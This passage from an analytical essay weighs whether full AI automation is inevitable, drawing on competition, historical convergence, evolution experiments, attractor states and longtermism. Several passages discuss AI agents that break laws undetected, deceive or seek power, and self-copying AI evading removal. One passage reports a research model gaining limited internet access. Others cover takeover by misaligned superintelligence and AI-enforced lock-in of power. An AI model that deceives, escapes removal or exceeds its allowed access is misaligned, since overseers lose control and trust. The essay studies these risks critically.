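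Part of Drago's case is out of date, because it relied on the poor performance of AI agents in 2025, and OpenAI's figures show that agents have improved a great deal since. Drago also concedes that the opportunity may close, because once ordinary people run out of money, they can't pay for tools that keep them employed. If that is right, the market is path dependent, and early investment could decide which kind of AI wins.

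### What could end the competition?

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Three things might prevent this. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Countries or other groups could coordinate without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors.

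If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each safeguard a 30% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed gets a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three fail. Lowering the limit to 5% would mean giving each a 63% chance. Assadi adds that these figures need reducing for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. As with the list in *AI Survival Stories*, the estimate would also be too high if there were another way to avoid the outcome.

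Coordination is sometimes possible without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one each day, policing the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Assadi suggests that AI might make agreements easier by helping to negotiate them or by enforcing them. But technology can also help people cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write warhead-inspection software that appeared to work properly but would accept fakes, and the winner's program accepted an object with very little nuclear material.

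A world government carries its own danger, since it could become a global tyranny with no outside rivals to weaken it.

Competition could lead to different evolutionary futures, depending on which advantages appear first, even if nobody can choose among them. Assadi's analysis supports the worry that humanity won't choose its future, but not the stronger claim that the future is already fixed.

### Natural selection or domestication?

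Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts more specifically that competition will favor deceptive, power-seeking AI systems that are indifferent to people. Over many generations, he expects such systems to become the most influential, even if some developers build better ones. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all these requirements. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it.

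In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same requirements. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have often chosen gentle, obedient ones. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to keep and copy. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would become dangerous if it "went feral" and copied itself without human control. They also warn that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed it for killing.

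The two philosophers quote Darwin's remark that people can select only for "external and visible characters", which reveals a weakness in their reply. A company can see an agent's profits more easily than it can see whether the agent broke the law to make them. Suppose agents with the looser rule start as 1% of all agents and leave 3% more copies than the others in each generation. They will make up 16% of the total after 100 generations and 99% after 300. But if inspectors find and remove 5% of them in each generation, they will gradually die out. Domestication therefore protects people here only if inspectors remove enough of these agents to offset their advantage in copying.

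In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers a related objection from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might affect their control over it, whereas farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over the animal. Boudry responds that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That is weak reassurance, because a chess program never acts outside the game.

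Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect attempts to remove self-copying AI would favour the versions best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and security software. On both accounts, the kind of AI that competition produces depends on who controls the copying and what they can detect, so market rivalry alone doesn't make selfish AI inevitable.

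### Steering a technology that will arrive anyway

Someone who thinks a technology is inevitable can still try to influence when it arrives and what form it takes. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power before either could compete with fossil fuels, and that support helped make them cheap. People were always going to want energy, but they had some choice about how to produce it.

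Keller, a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar point in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to run one forever. But Canada and Australia gained power gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. "Independence", like "full automation", is a broad term that covers very different outcomes. People in India could have considered independence inevitable and still cared enormously about how it happened.

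Predicting that something is inevitable can also help bring it about. Drago notes that Mechanize is recruiting, and engineers have less reason to refuse a job if they think someone else will do the work anyway. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to represent individual people.

A simple game shows when such beliefs matter. Two companies each get 10 points if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A company expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than two-thirds. If both believe a race is inevitable, both will race and get 4 points each instead of 10. But if racing alone were worth 12 points, each company would do better by racing whatever it believed, so optimism would not prevent a race without an enforceable agreement.

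### Four attempts at restraint

Past attempts to restrain technology provide some evidence about whether societies can give up a large advantage. Barnett and colleagues discuss several themselves.

**Nuclear power** nearly ended in the United States. They consider this an easy case, because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could do much the same job at a similar price. But Assadi treats restrictions on nuclear power as a real sacrifice, since many countries limit it more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Countries can apparently bear a moderate disadvantage for decades.

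**Nuclear weapons** have no comparable substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Still, restraint has helped to keep them out of most countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency encourages it by helping countries with civilian nuclear power and withholding that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. Whether restraint succeeds therefore depends on the outcome it is meant to prevent. With AI, a single builder might be enough for a superintelligence to cause extinction, while full automation of the world's economy requires nearly every country to take part.

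**Human cloning** seems to be an exception, as Barnett and colleagues admit. But they point out that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about AI, which can give an advantage within months.

Attempts to restrain a technology can fail, as they did with encryption. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a government back door. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, spread in the same way, and nobody can recall them after release. Training a new leading model is easier to restrict because it requires enormous data centres.

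Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues could explain any result by saying that a technology offered a decisive advantage if people built it and didn't if they gave it up. Barnett and colleagues explain their cases after the fact, so the cases illustrate their rule more than they test it. A test would require someone to rate how much advantage a technology offers, and how good its substitutes are, before knowing whether restraint had worked.

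### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Companies did hold back at times in 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

These pauses were short enough to use up little of OpenAI's lead. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind the strongest public ones. Longer waits would use up more of a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If a company had a hypothetical lead of four months, one 90-day wait would use up three-quarters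 of it. A second would put the company behind a rival that never waited, unless the rival's progress depended on copying the leader.

A law could make all American companies wait together. Amodei proposes legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Getting foreign rivals to wait would require an agreement between governments. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

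Existing law may make voluntary agreements harder. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption for such cooperation but welcomed guidance from regulators.

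The lawsuit shows that governments maintain some kinds of competition on purpose. Assadi distinguishes competition that somebody set up for a purpose from competition that nobody controls. Congress could change the rules for American companies, but no authority has similar power over the United States and China.

A company that shows restraint doesn't always lose its position, either. The Next Web reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that the model still led the open-weight models on an independent index.

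All these measures delay AI or change how companies build it. None would prevent full automation, so they can't refute the claim that it will eventually arrive. Preventing it is much harder than delaying it, because everyone capable of building the technology has to hold back year after year, while a delay may need only the leaders to hold back for a while.

Barnett and colleagues argue as if delay would only postpone the technology. But they also expect engineers to correct its faults gradually, and a delay would give engineers more time to do that. By their own reasoning, then, a delay could change how safe the technology is when it arrives.

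## What does history show about repeated outcomes?

Barnett and colleagues also use history to argue for inevitability. Different people have often made the same invention at about the same time, and civilisations that had never met have turned out alike. If different paths led to the same results in the past, they may do so with AI.

Nobody can rerun history to check whether different starting points lead to the same outcome, but some cases come close. The best involve societies that started apart, had little contact and faced similar pressures. Societies in contact may have ended up alike because one copied the other. Differences between societies are weak evidence against convergence if the societies faced different pressures. For example, a desert people's lack of boats doesn't show that islanders could have done without them.

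Such comparisons can easily mislead if they count only successes. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but as Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), biologists rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved the trait. Five cases would be much stronger evidence of a tendency if six lineages had faced those conditions than if 500 had.

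Contact can also be easy to miss. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each worked out the theory of natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. And almost any two things match if the description is broad enough. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argues that the electric light bulb was inevitable, since 23 people had invented one before Thomas Edison, but that a bulb with a carbonised bamboo filament was not.

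### Inventions with several inventors

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, the telephone and sunspots, which four observers found in 1611. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Merton wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. In 1961 he had taken the stronger view, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only those made once need explaining.

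One explanation is that researchers abandon a problem when they see others solving it first. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions after noticing that several authors had begun to pursue the same line of research. The historical record therefore misses some duplicates. But this explanation makes Merton's claim almost impossible to refute, because any discovery with a single author might have had a rival who gave up.

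Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like the one from 1922 show only that duplicates are possible, because they leave out discoveries made only once. Chance alone would also produce many duplicates if enough people were working. Suppose the number of people who find each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. If the average is one finder per discovery, 37% of possible discoveries have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. About 42% of the discoveries people made would then be duplicates, even though they had missed more than a third of the possible ones. With an average of three finders, they would miss only 5%. So a long list of duplicates shows that many people were working on the same problems, but not that somebody was bound to solve each one.

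According to Kelly, the psychologist Dean Simonton found a Poisson pattern in 1,546 historical cases. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analysed more than 40 million journal articles and instead found a long tail, in which a few breakthroughs have far more duplicates than chance would produce. They also found that duplicates are not independent of one another. The researchers still side with Merton, but they treat papers as duplicates if each independently displaces the same older work in later papers' references. Two quite different methods could therefore count as duplicates if both made the same older method obsolete.

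Estimates of how often duplication happens are low. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their finished protein models in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein, which happened with 2.9% of proteins. At most about 0.02% of successful US patent applications led to a formal ruling on who had invented something first. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will think of an idea and publish it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will do so within 20 years.

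That calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy finds that duplicates are more common for ideas people already know will be big. AI that can do most jobs is one of these ideas. Several rich companies are trying to build it, so its arrival depends much less on any one inventor than the arrival of an ordinary patented invention does.

Periods when scientists lost contact provide a better test than lists. During the First World War, the share of citations to enemy scientists fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. Around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on such problems. Researchers evidently make the same discoveries partly because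 they read the same papers.

Even when something is invented several times, people may use it differently. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently found a formula for working out whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Only two teams used it in their experiments, and one of them built the bomb. The transistor also appeared twice in 1948, at Bell Labs in the United States and at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris. The United States invested heavily in semiconductors, while France put its money into nuclear power and Westinghouse closed the laboratory. Kelly, who believes inventions are inevitable, concludes that the particulars often matter more to us than the inevitable part.

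### Aztecs and Spaniards

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, cities with street grids, currency, dyed cotton, the number zero, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes.

Contact can't explain these similarities, which makes them better evidence than the telephone. But the list contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Spain got zero from India by way of the Arab world, for example, and the Aztecs had inherited much from earlier Mesoamerican peoples. The list compares two halves of the world, so it provides only one pair of cases, however many features it includes.

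It also leaves out the differences. The Spanish had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none. Drago adds that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, although the Maya had a road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. Still, a llama is much weaker than an ox, so carts were probably less useful in the Americas, and the two halves of the world didn't face quite the same pressures.

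How similar the two societies look depends largely on which features are compared. They look nearly identical on the list that Barnett and colleagues give, but would seem to have almost nothing in common on a list of steel, guns, carts, ploughs and sailing ships. It would be fairer to choose the features first, perhaps by drawing fifty techniques at random from a catalogue of Spanish crafts, and then count how many the Aztecs had.

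Many of the shared features are associated with dense farming populations, which have harvests to tax and water to manage. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that large-scale farming tends to produce nobles and officials, but less to the idea that every society will develop them. As Drago notes, people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states and solved coordination problems in other ways.

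The differences between Spanish and Aztec society also mattered a great deal. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, two years after Cortés landed. Smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies contributed much to the Spanish victory, but so did steel and horses. Someone who knew only what the two societies had in common could not have predicted which would rule Mexico.

### Eyes, beaks and fingers

Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern in biology. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes with a cornea, lens, iris and retina. Light has to bend in a certain way to form a sharp image, so there may be few good designs for such an eye.

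But insects see well enough with another type of eye, the compound eye, which has many small lenses. Animals can also do the same job with very different bodies. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of wood. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. They differ because each adapted the body parts it inherited from its ancestors.

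Some types of animal evolved only once. Blount and colleagues list elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins, the group that includes humans. They also describe New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats. It had giant flightless birds, flightless parrots and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground, but nothing like the deer or mice we would expect if evolution always filled the same roles in the same way.

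Lineages that evolve similar bodies may also have a hidden connection. Distant relatives can inherit the same ancient genetic switches, which make some features easier to evolve again, so the similarity may come partly from shared ancestry.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, his team moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. Every 500 generations, they froze samples that they could later revive.

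The twelve populations evolved alike in some ways. All grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that after 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent.

The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat it. Its flask became visibly cloudier with cells, the biologist Jeffrey Barrick says in Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that the other eleven populations still couldn't eat citrate after 80,000 generations.

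To find out why, Blount's team revived bacteria from 16 points in that population's past and let them evolve again in thousands of trials. Citrate use reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier mutation had apparently made this possible, though it did not by itself let the bacteria use citrate.

Other biologists think the case shows less than this. Minnich and Hovde (2025) gave another strain of *E. coli* only citrate to eat, and it repeatedly evolved the ability to use it within 12 to 100 generations. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, they argue that Lenski's strain lacks a working gene that theirs has, and that with their strain all twelve flasks would probably have changed quickly. If they are right, citrate use is a poor example of evolution depending on a rare accident. But the outcome would still have depended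 on which strain Lenski happened to choose, and a forecaster who didn't know about the broken gene would have predicted the wrong result.

### When evolution repeats itself

Losos says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that the real question is why convergence happens in some cases and not in others, and that it isn't useful for biologists just to keep collecting examples of each.

The 2018 review of 51 laboratory studies, covering 17 species, gives a partial answer. Populations evolve most similarly in overall fitness, less so in their physical traits and least in their exact mutations. They also evolve more similarly when their founders are closely related and when there are fewer good solutions. If fitness is pictured as height on a landscape, populations that keep climbing will all reach the same top when there is only one hill, but when there are several, each may climb the nearest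 and get stuck there.

In one experiment, a shared environment partly erased the effects of different histories. Researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations and switched their food from glucose to maltose, another sugar. The bacteria at first differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 more generations they were nearly equal. In other experiments, longer separation, or separation in more different environments, left differences that were harder to erase.

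Later results are mostly similar. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026), N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues evolved ten populations of one yeast species for 10,000 generations in the same conditions that researchers had used for another species. Every population became fitter, and populations of the same species tended to adapt in similar ways. The two species share about three-quarters of their genes, but they relied on different ones to adapt.

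Evolution can also repeat itself in the wild. Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, tracked ten populations of a Californian stick insect, some for more than 20 years. In all ten, striped insects tended to become rarer after a year in which they had become more common, and vice versa. Predators probably learn to look for whichever kind is common, which gives the rare kind an advantage. This pushes the numbers back towards a balance, which makes the pattern predictable. But this kind of selection works only on variation that already exists. Over longer periods, new mutations matter more, and Nosil and colleagues found those harder to predict.

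### Forecasts that societies would grow alike

Some past forecasts that whole societies would converge are now old enough to check. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr and three other American economists argued that industrialisation would make countries more alike, no matter who started it. Factories need educated workers, cities and large organisations. Educated workers would want more say, so even dictatorships would end up sharing power among the state, managers and organised groups.

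Countries with very different governments built mass school systems and large cities, and their birth rates fell, as the first half of the forecast predicted. The second half was much less accurate. Kerr and his co-authors had assumed that a government can't run a complex economy without sharing power, but China became the world's largest manufacturer under one-party rule, so the assumption was false for at least several decades. Even rich democracies still organise work differently. About two-thirds of Swedish employees are in unions, compared with about a tenth of American employees.

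In 1961, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen similarly suggested that communist and capitalist economies were moving towards the same mixture of planning and markets. Instead, most of the communist economies largely abandoned central planning after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Tinbergen had assumed that both systems would keep reforming gradually, but the communist system broke down.

In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that liberal democracy might be the "final form of human government". He meant that no rival idea of how to govern would replace it, not that wars and other events would stop. His reasons, given in a 1992 book, were that modern science and industry push countries towards market economies and that people's desire for recognition as equals pushes countries towards democracy.

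Democracy spread in the 1990s, but the monitoring group Freedom House found that from 2006 onwards, more countries lost freedom than gained it every year for well over a decade. Russia returned to autocracy, and income per person in China rose more than tenfold without competitive national elections. Markets spread much further than democracy, so the first of Fukuyama's two pressures seems to have been stronger than the second. One likely reason is that people can also feel recognized by belonging to a powerful nation, which an autocrat can offer.

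No rival to democracy has won worldwide appeal, and history isn't over yet, so Fukuyama could still be right. But he set no deadline, so no number of bad decades for democracy could refute him.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter also had several inventors in different countries. Its keyboard is the standard example of path dependence. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had survived because typists learned it, so offices bought machines that used it, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. He thought this had kept the world from switching to a better layout, which August Dvorak patented in 1936. He cited US Navy tests in which faster typing soon repaid the cost of retraining.

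The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found the Navy tests badly designed and reported that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. If Dvorak's layout is hardly better, the world has lost little by not adopting it, and QWERTY is poor evidence that past events can leave people stuck with bad technology.

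Keyboard layouts are good evidence that an early choice tends to last when several options work about equally well. French keyboards begin with AZERTY and German ones with QWERTZ, and both layouts have lasted for generations in neighboring countries.

### What tends to recur

The results that recur in these cases are mostly broad functions that bring a reward at every step of their development, such as growing faster on glucose, forming a sharp image, carrying a voice down a wire or teaching workers to read. Results that depend on a long series of unrewarded steps recur less reliably, as do details that make little difference to success, like the order of keys on a keyboard. Countries with the same machines have also differed for decades in who holds power and how they treat people without it.

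Full automation looks like the first kind of result. Employers would profit from each task they automate, long before automating everything, so these cases give some support to the forecast that full automation will eventually arrive. They give much less support to forecasts about who will control the AI or how well people will live alongside it. Extinction is even harder to judge from history, since nobody has built a superintelligence before.

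AI companies also fail the test of having little contact, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. If they all end up with similar systems, that won't prove no other kind was possible. Typists in Britain, Canada and Australia all use QWERTY because it spread from a single early choice, not because each country discovered it separately. The more closely a design's users are connected, the faster it will spread.

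## Will the world settle into a lasting state?

Some philosophers expect advanced AI to make it possible for important arrangements, such as who holds power and what they value, to last for millions of years. The world might then settle into an attractor state, one that tends to persist once entered. Whether that would support a convergence argument depends on how many such states there are and what determines which one the world enters.

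### Attractors, basins and absorbing states

A marble dropped into a bowl can stop in only one place, but on a tray with two hollows it can stop in either, depending on where it lands. The *basin of attraction* of a hollow is the set of starting points from which the marble ends up there. Small differences in starting point matter most near the edge of a basin. Two raindrops that land a few metres apart on a ridge in the Rocky Mountains can flow to different oceans, but on the plains they would almost certainly flow to the same one.

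A hard knock can send the marble from one hollow to the other, so an attractor isn't always permanent. An *absorbing state* is one that a process can enter but never leave. For example, a gambler might bet £1 at a time on a fair coin and stop when she has either £10 or nothing. Both are absorbing states, and she is practically certain to reach one. If she starts with £3, she has a 30% chance of stopping with £10 and a 70% chance of going broke. Winning the first bet raises her chance of reaching £10 to 40%.

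### Settling down without converging

Two games with coloured balls show how a process can settle down with or without converging on one outcome. In the first, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, a player draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds a ball of the *other* colour. If red gets ahead, the player becomes more likely to draw red and therefore to add blue, which pulls the share of red back down. In the long run the share of red approaches 50%, whatever happened in the early draws.

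If you instead add a ball of the *same* colour as the one you drew, you get Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The share of red still settles down, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, three red draws in a row raise red's share by less than 0.3 percentage points. But the share can settle at any value. When the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

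The early draws have most of the influence. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with a lasting majority, and if the first three are red, it has a 94% chance. Before the first draw, someone who knew the rules could confidently predict that the share would stop changing, but would have no idea what the final share would be. So evidence that the world will settle down is not evidence that different futures lead to the same outcome. Conversations between chatbots also settled differently depending on the model.

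### One word for two opposed arguments

The valley that Barnett and colleagues describe has a single bottom, where the stream ends up wherever it starts. Early choices therefore *wash out*, meaning that their effects fade until they no longer matter. If there are several valleys, a small early choice might instead decide where everything ends up. People use the word "attractor" in both arguments, so showing that the world has attractors isn't enough to support either.

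In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. An obvious objection is that these effects fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of some decisions, but describe conditions under which it would be false. There must be at least two very long-lasting states, one better than the other. The world must not be in either yet, but might soon enter one. And people must be able to affect now which one it is likely to enter. The paper calls such long-lasting states "persistent states", while an earlier version called them "attractor states".

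Human extinction is their clearest example of a persistent state. They also discuss a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, and a dictator who hands power to a superintelligence built to pursue his ideology after his death. To illustrate the stakes, they assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, or about ten billion a century for a million years, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on bed nets against malaria.

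### How quickly does the start stop mattering?

That comparison assumes the difference will last. To see how much depends on this, suppose the world is always in either a good state or a bad one. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which a good world turns bad, and *b* the rate at which a bad world turns good. Take one world that starts good and another that starts bad. After *t* years, the gap between their chances of being good is:

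gap = exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)

The effect of a good or bad start lasts only until the world switches to the other state, so the rates at which good worlds turn bad and bad worlds turn good both matter.

Suppose *a* is 0.4% and *b* is 0.6%, which makes a combined rate of 1% a year. After a century, a world that started good has a 75% chance of being good, and one that started bad has a 38% chance. The gap has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 37. After a millennium it is 0.005 points, and both worlds have about a 60% chance of being good. The starting state hardly matters after a thousand years, even though each state lasts well over a century on average, which is long by political standards.

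At this rate, the difference Greaves and MacAskill hope to make would be worth about 100 years of a better world instead of a million. The benefit of $100 would fall from 100 lives to 0.01, which is less than the bed nets achieve. On the smallest of their three estimates of how many people are still to come, 10¹⁴, bed nets do more good whenever the combined rate is above 0.4% a year. Their larger estimates include many people who would live much later, when more of the effect would have faded.

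Moving the world from a bad state to a good one makes a lasting difference only if the bad state would also have lasted. If a bad world usually became good on its own within 20 years, then moving it into the good state today would gain only about 20 years, even if the good state lasted forever.

The same arithmetic applies to predictions of disaster. Disempowerment is permanent by definition, so anyone who predicts it has to show both that people would lose control and that they would have almost no chance of regaining it. If they had a 0.1% chance of regaining it each year, the chance that they still lacked control would be 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000.

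### Tarsney's model

Tarsney uses a formula of the same kind, exp(−*rt*), to compare spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on preventing catastrophes that would end civilisation. The combined yearly rate of events that would undo the effect of the spending is *r*. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place anyway.

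Tarsney deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that the $1 million raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only two in 100 trillion. If civilisation later spreads to other stars, preventing catastrophe is the better choice if *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If people stay on Earth, *r* must be below about 1 in 83 million, which he considers extremely demanding. With more generous assumptions about the effect of the money and the size of the future population, the limit for an Earthbound civilisation rises to about 1 in 170.

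Nobody knows what *r* is, and this uncertainty raises the effect we should expect to remain in the far future. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. After 10,000 years, practically none of the effect remains at the higher rate, but 90% remains at the lower one, so the average is 45%. Using the average rate of about 0.5% would wrongly suggest that almost nothing remains. Tarsney finds that even small chances of a very stable future can make preventing catastrophe the better choice on average. But the argument may then depend on probabilities of one in a billion billion or less, and many people doubt that such small probabilities should guide decisions.

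In a 2019 draft, Tarsney named two worries about attractors. One is that some are *weak attractors*, states that don't hold the world for long. For example, someone might help create fair institutions that last a century without affecting whether institutions are fair in a million years. He later suggested that preventing extinction may have longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because reforms are easier to undo and easier to achieve later if they fail now.

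*Neutral attractors* last, but they don't make the world reliably better or worse. A civilisation spread over many stars might survive for billions of years while shifting between good and terrible governments. If the good and the bad cancelled out, ensuring that this civilisation existed would be worth nothing on average. Tarsney doubts that they would balance exactly. But even a rough balance would shrink the benefit, and it might be hard to tell whether the good outweighed the bad.

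The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a stronger position in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024). He argues that every action has so many possible good and bad consequences that nobody can justifiably expect it to do non-negligible good a billion years from now. One possible reply, from the forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, is that influencing the far future doesn't always require predicting it, since the world could enter some attractor states soon. That makes the task easier, but people would still have to judge which state will be better for as long as it lasts. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) more moderately suggests that longtermism may apply to fewer decisions than many of its supporters think.

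### Could AI make power last?

MacAskill returned to the problem in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He accepts that societies have always kept changing, but doesn't think this shows that they always will, since a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it comes to rest. He expects advanced AI to weaken most of the things that have kept societies changing.

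| What has kept societies changing | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or people who no longer age, could hold power indefinitely |
| Each generation has its own values | People could choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their children |
| People change their minds | People could edit their own beliefs and make them permanent |
| Institutions drift away from their founders' aims | AI systems could enforce a fixed constitution |
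| Inventions upset the balance of power | People could run out of major things to invent |
| Rivals compete and invade | One power could dominate the world, or defence could become much easier than attack |

The constitution is the most detailed of these proposals, and MacAskill takes it from an earlier paper, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A government would give an AI system the goal of enforcing the constitution and put that system in charge of robot police and soldiers. It would keep copies in several places so that no single attack could destroy the system, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

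Space settlement could have a similar effect. If a group that settled a star system could easily defend it forever, whoever was strongest or richest when settlement began might keep most of the universe. The first allocation would have a lasting effect on the outcome, as the early draws do in Pólya's urn.

MacAskill follows the same earlier paper in treating lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will eventually turn out. The feature can keep changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different a thousand years later, but which country won could still have shaped everything that followed.

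The table makes lasting power look easier to achieve than it is. A regime has to survive every source of change, so removing most of them may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six sources has a 0.1% chance each year of bringing down the regime. Even if the rulers eliminated five of them, the regime would still have an even chance of falling to the sixth within 700 years.

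MacAskill answers that rulers could keep reducing the danger. A government that secured its power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If each period carries a 10% risk of losing power, the regime will eventually fall, but it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years because each is twice as long as the last. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

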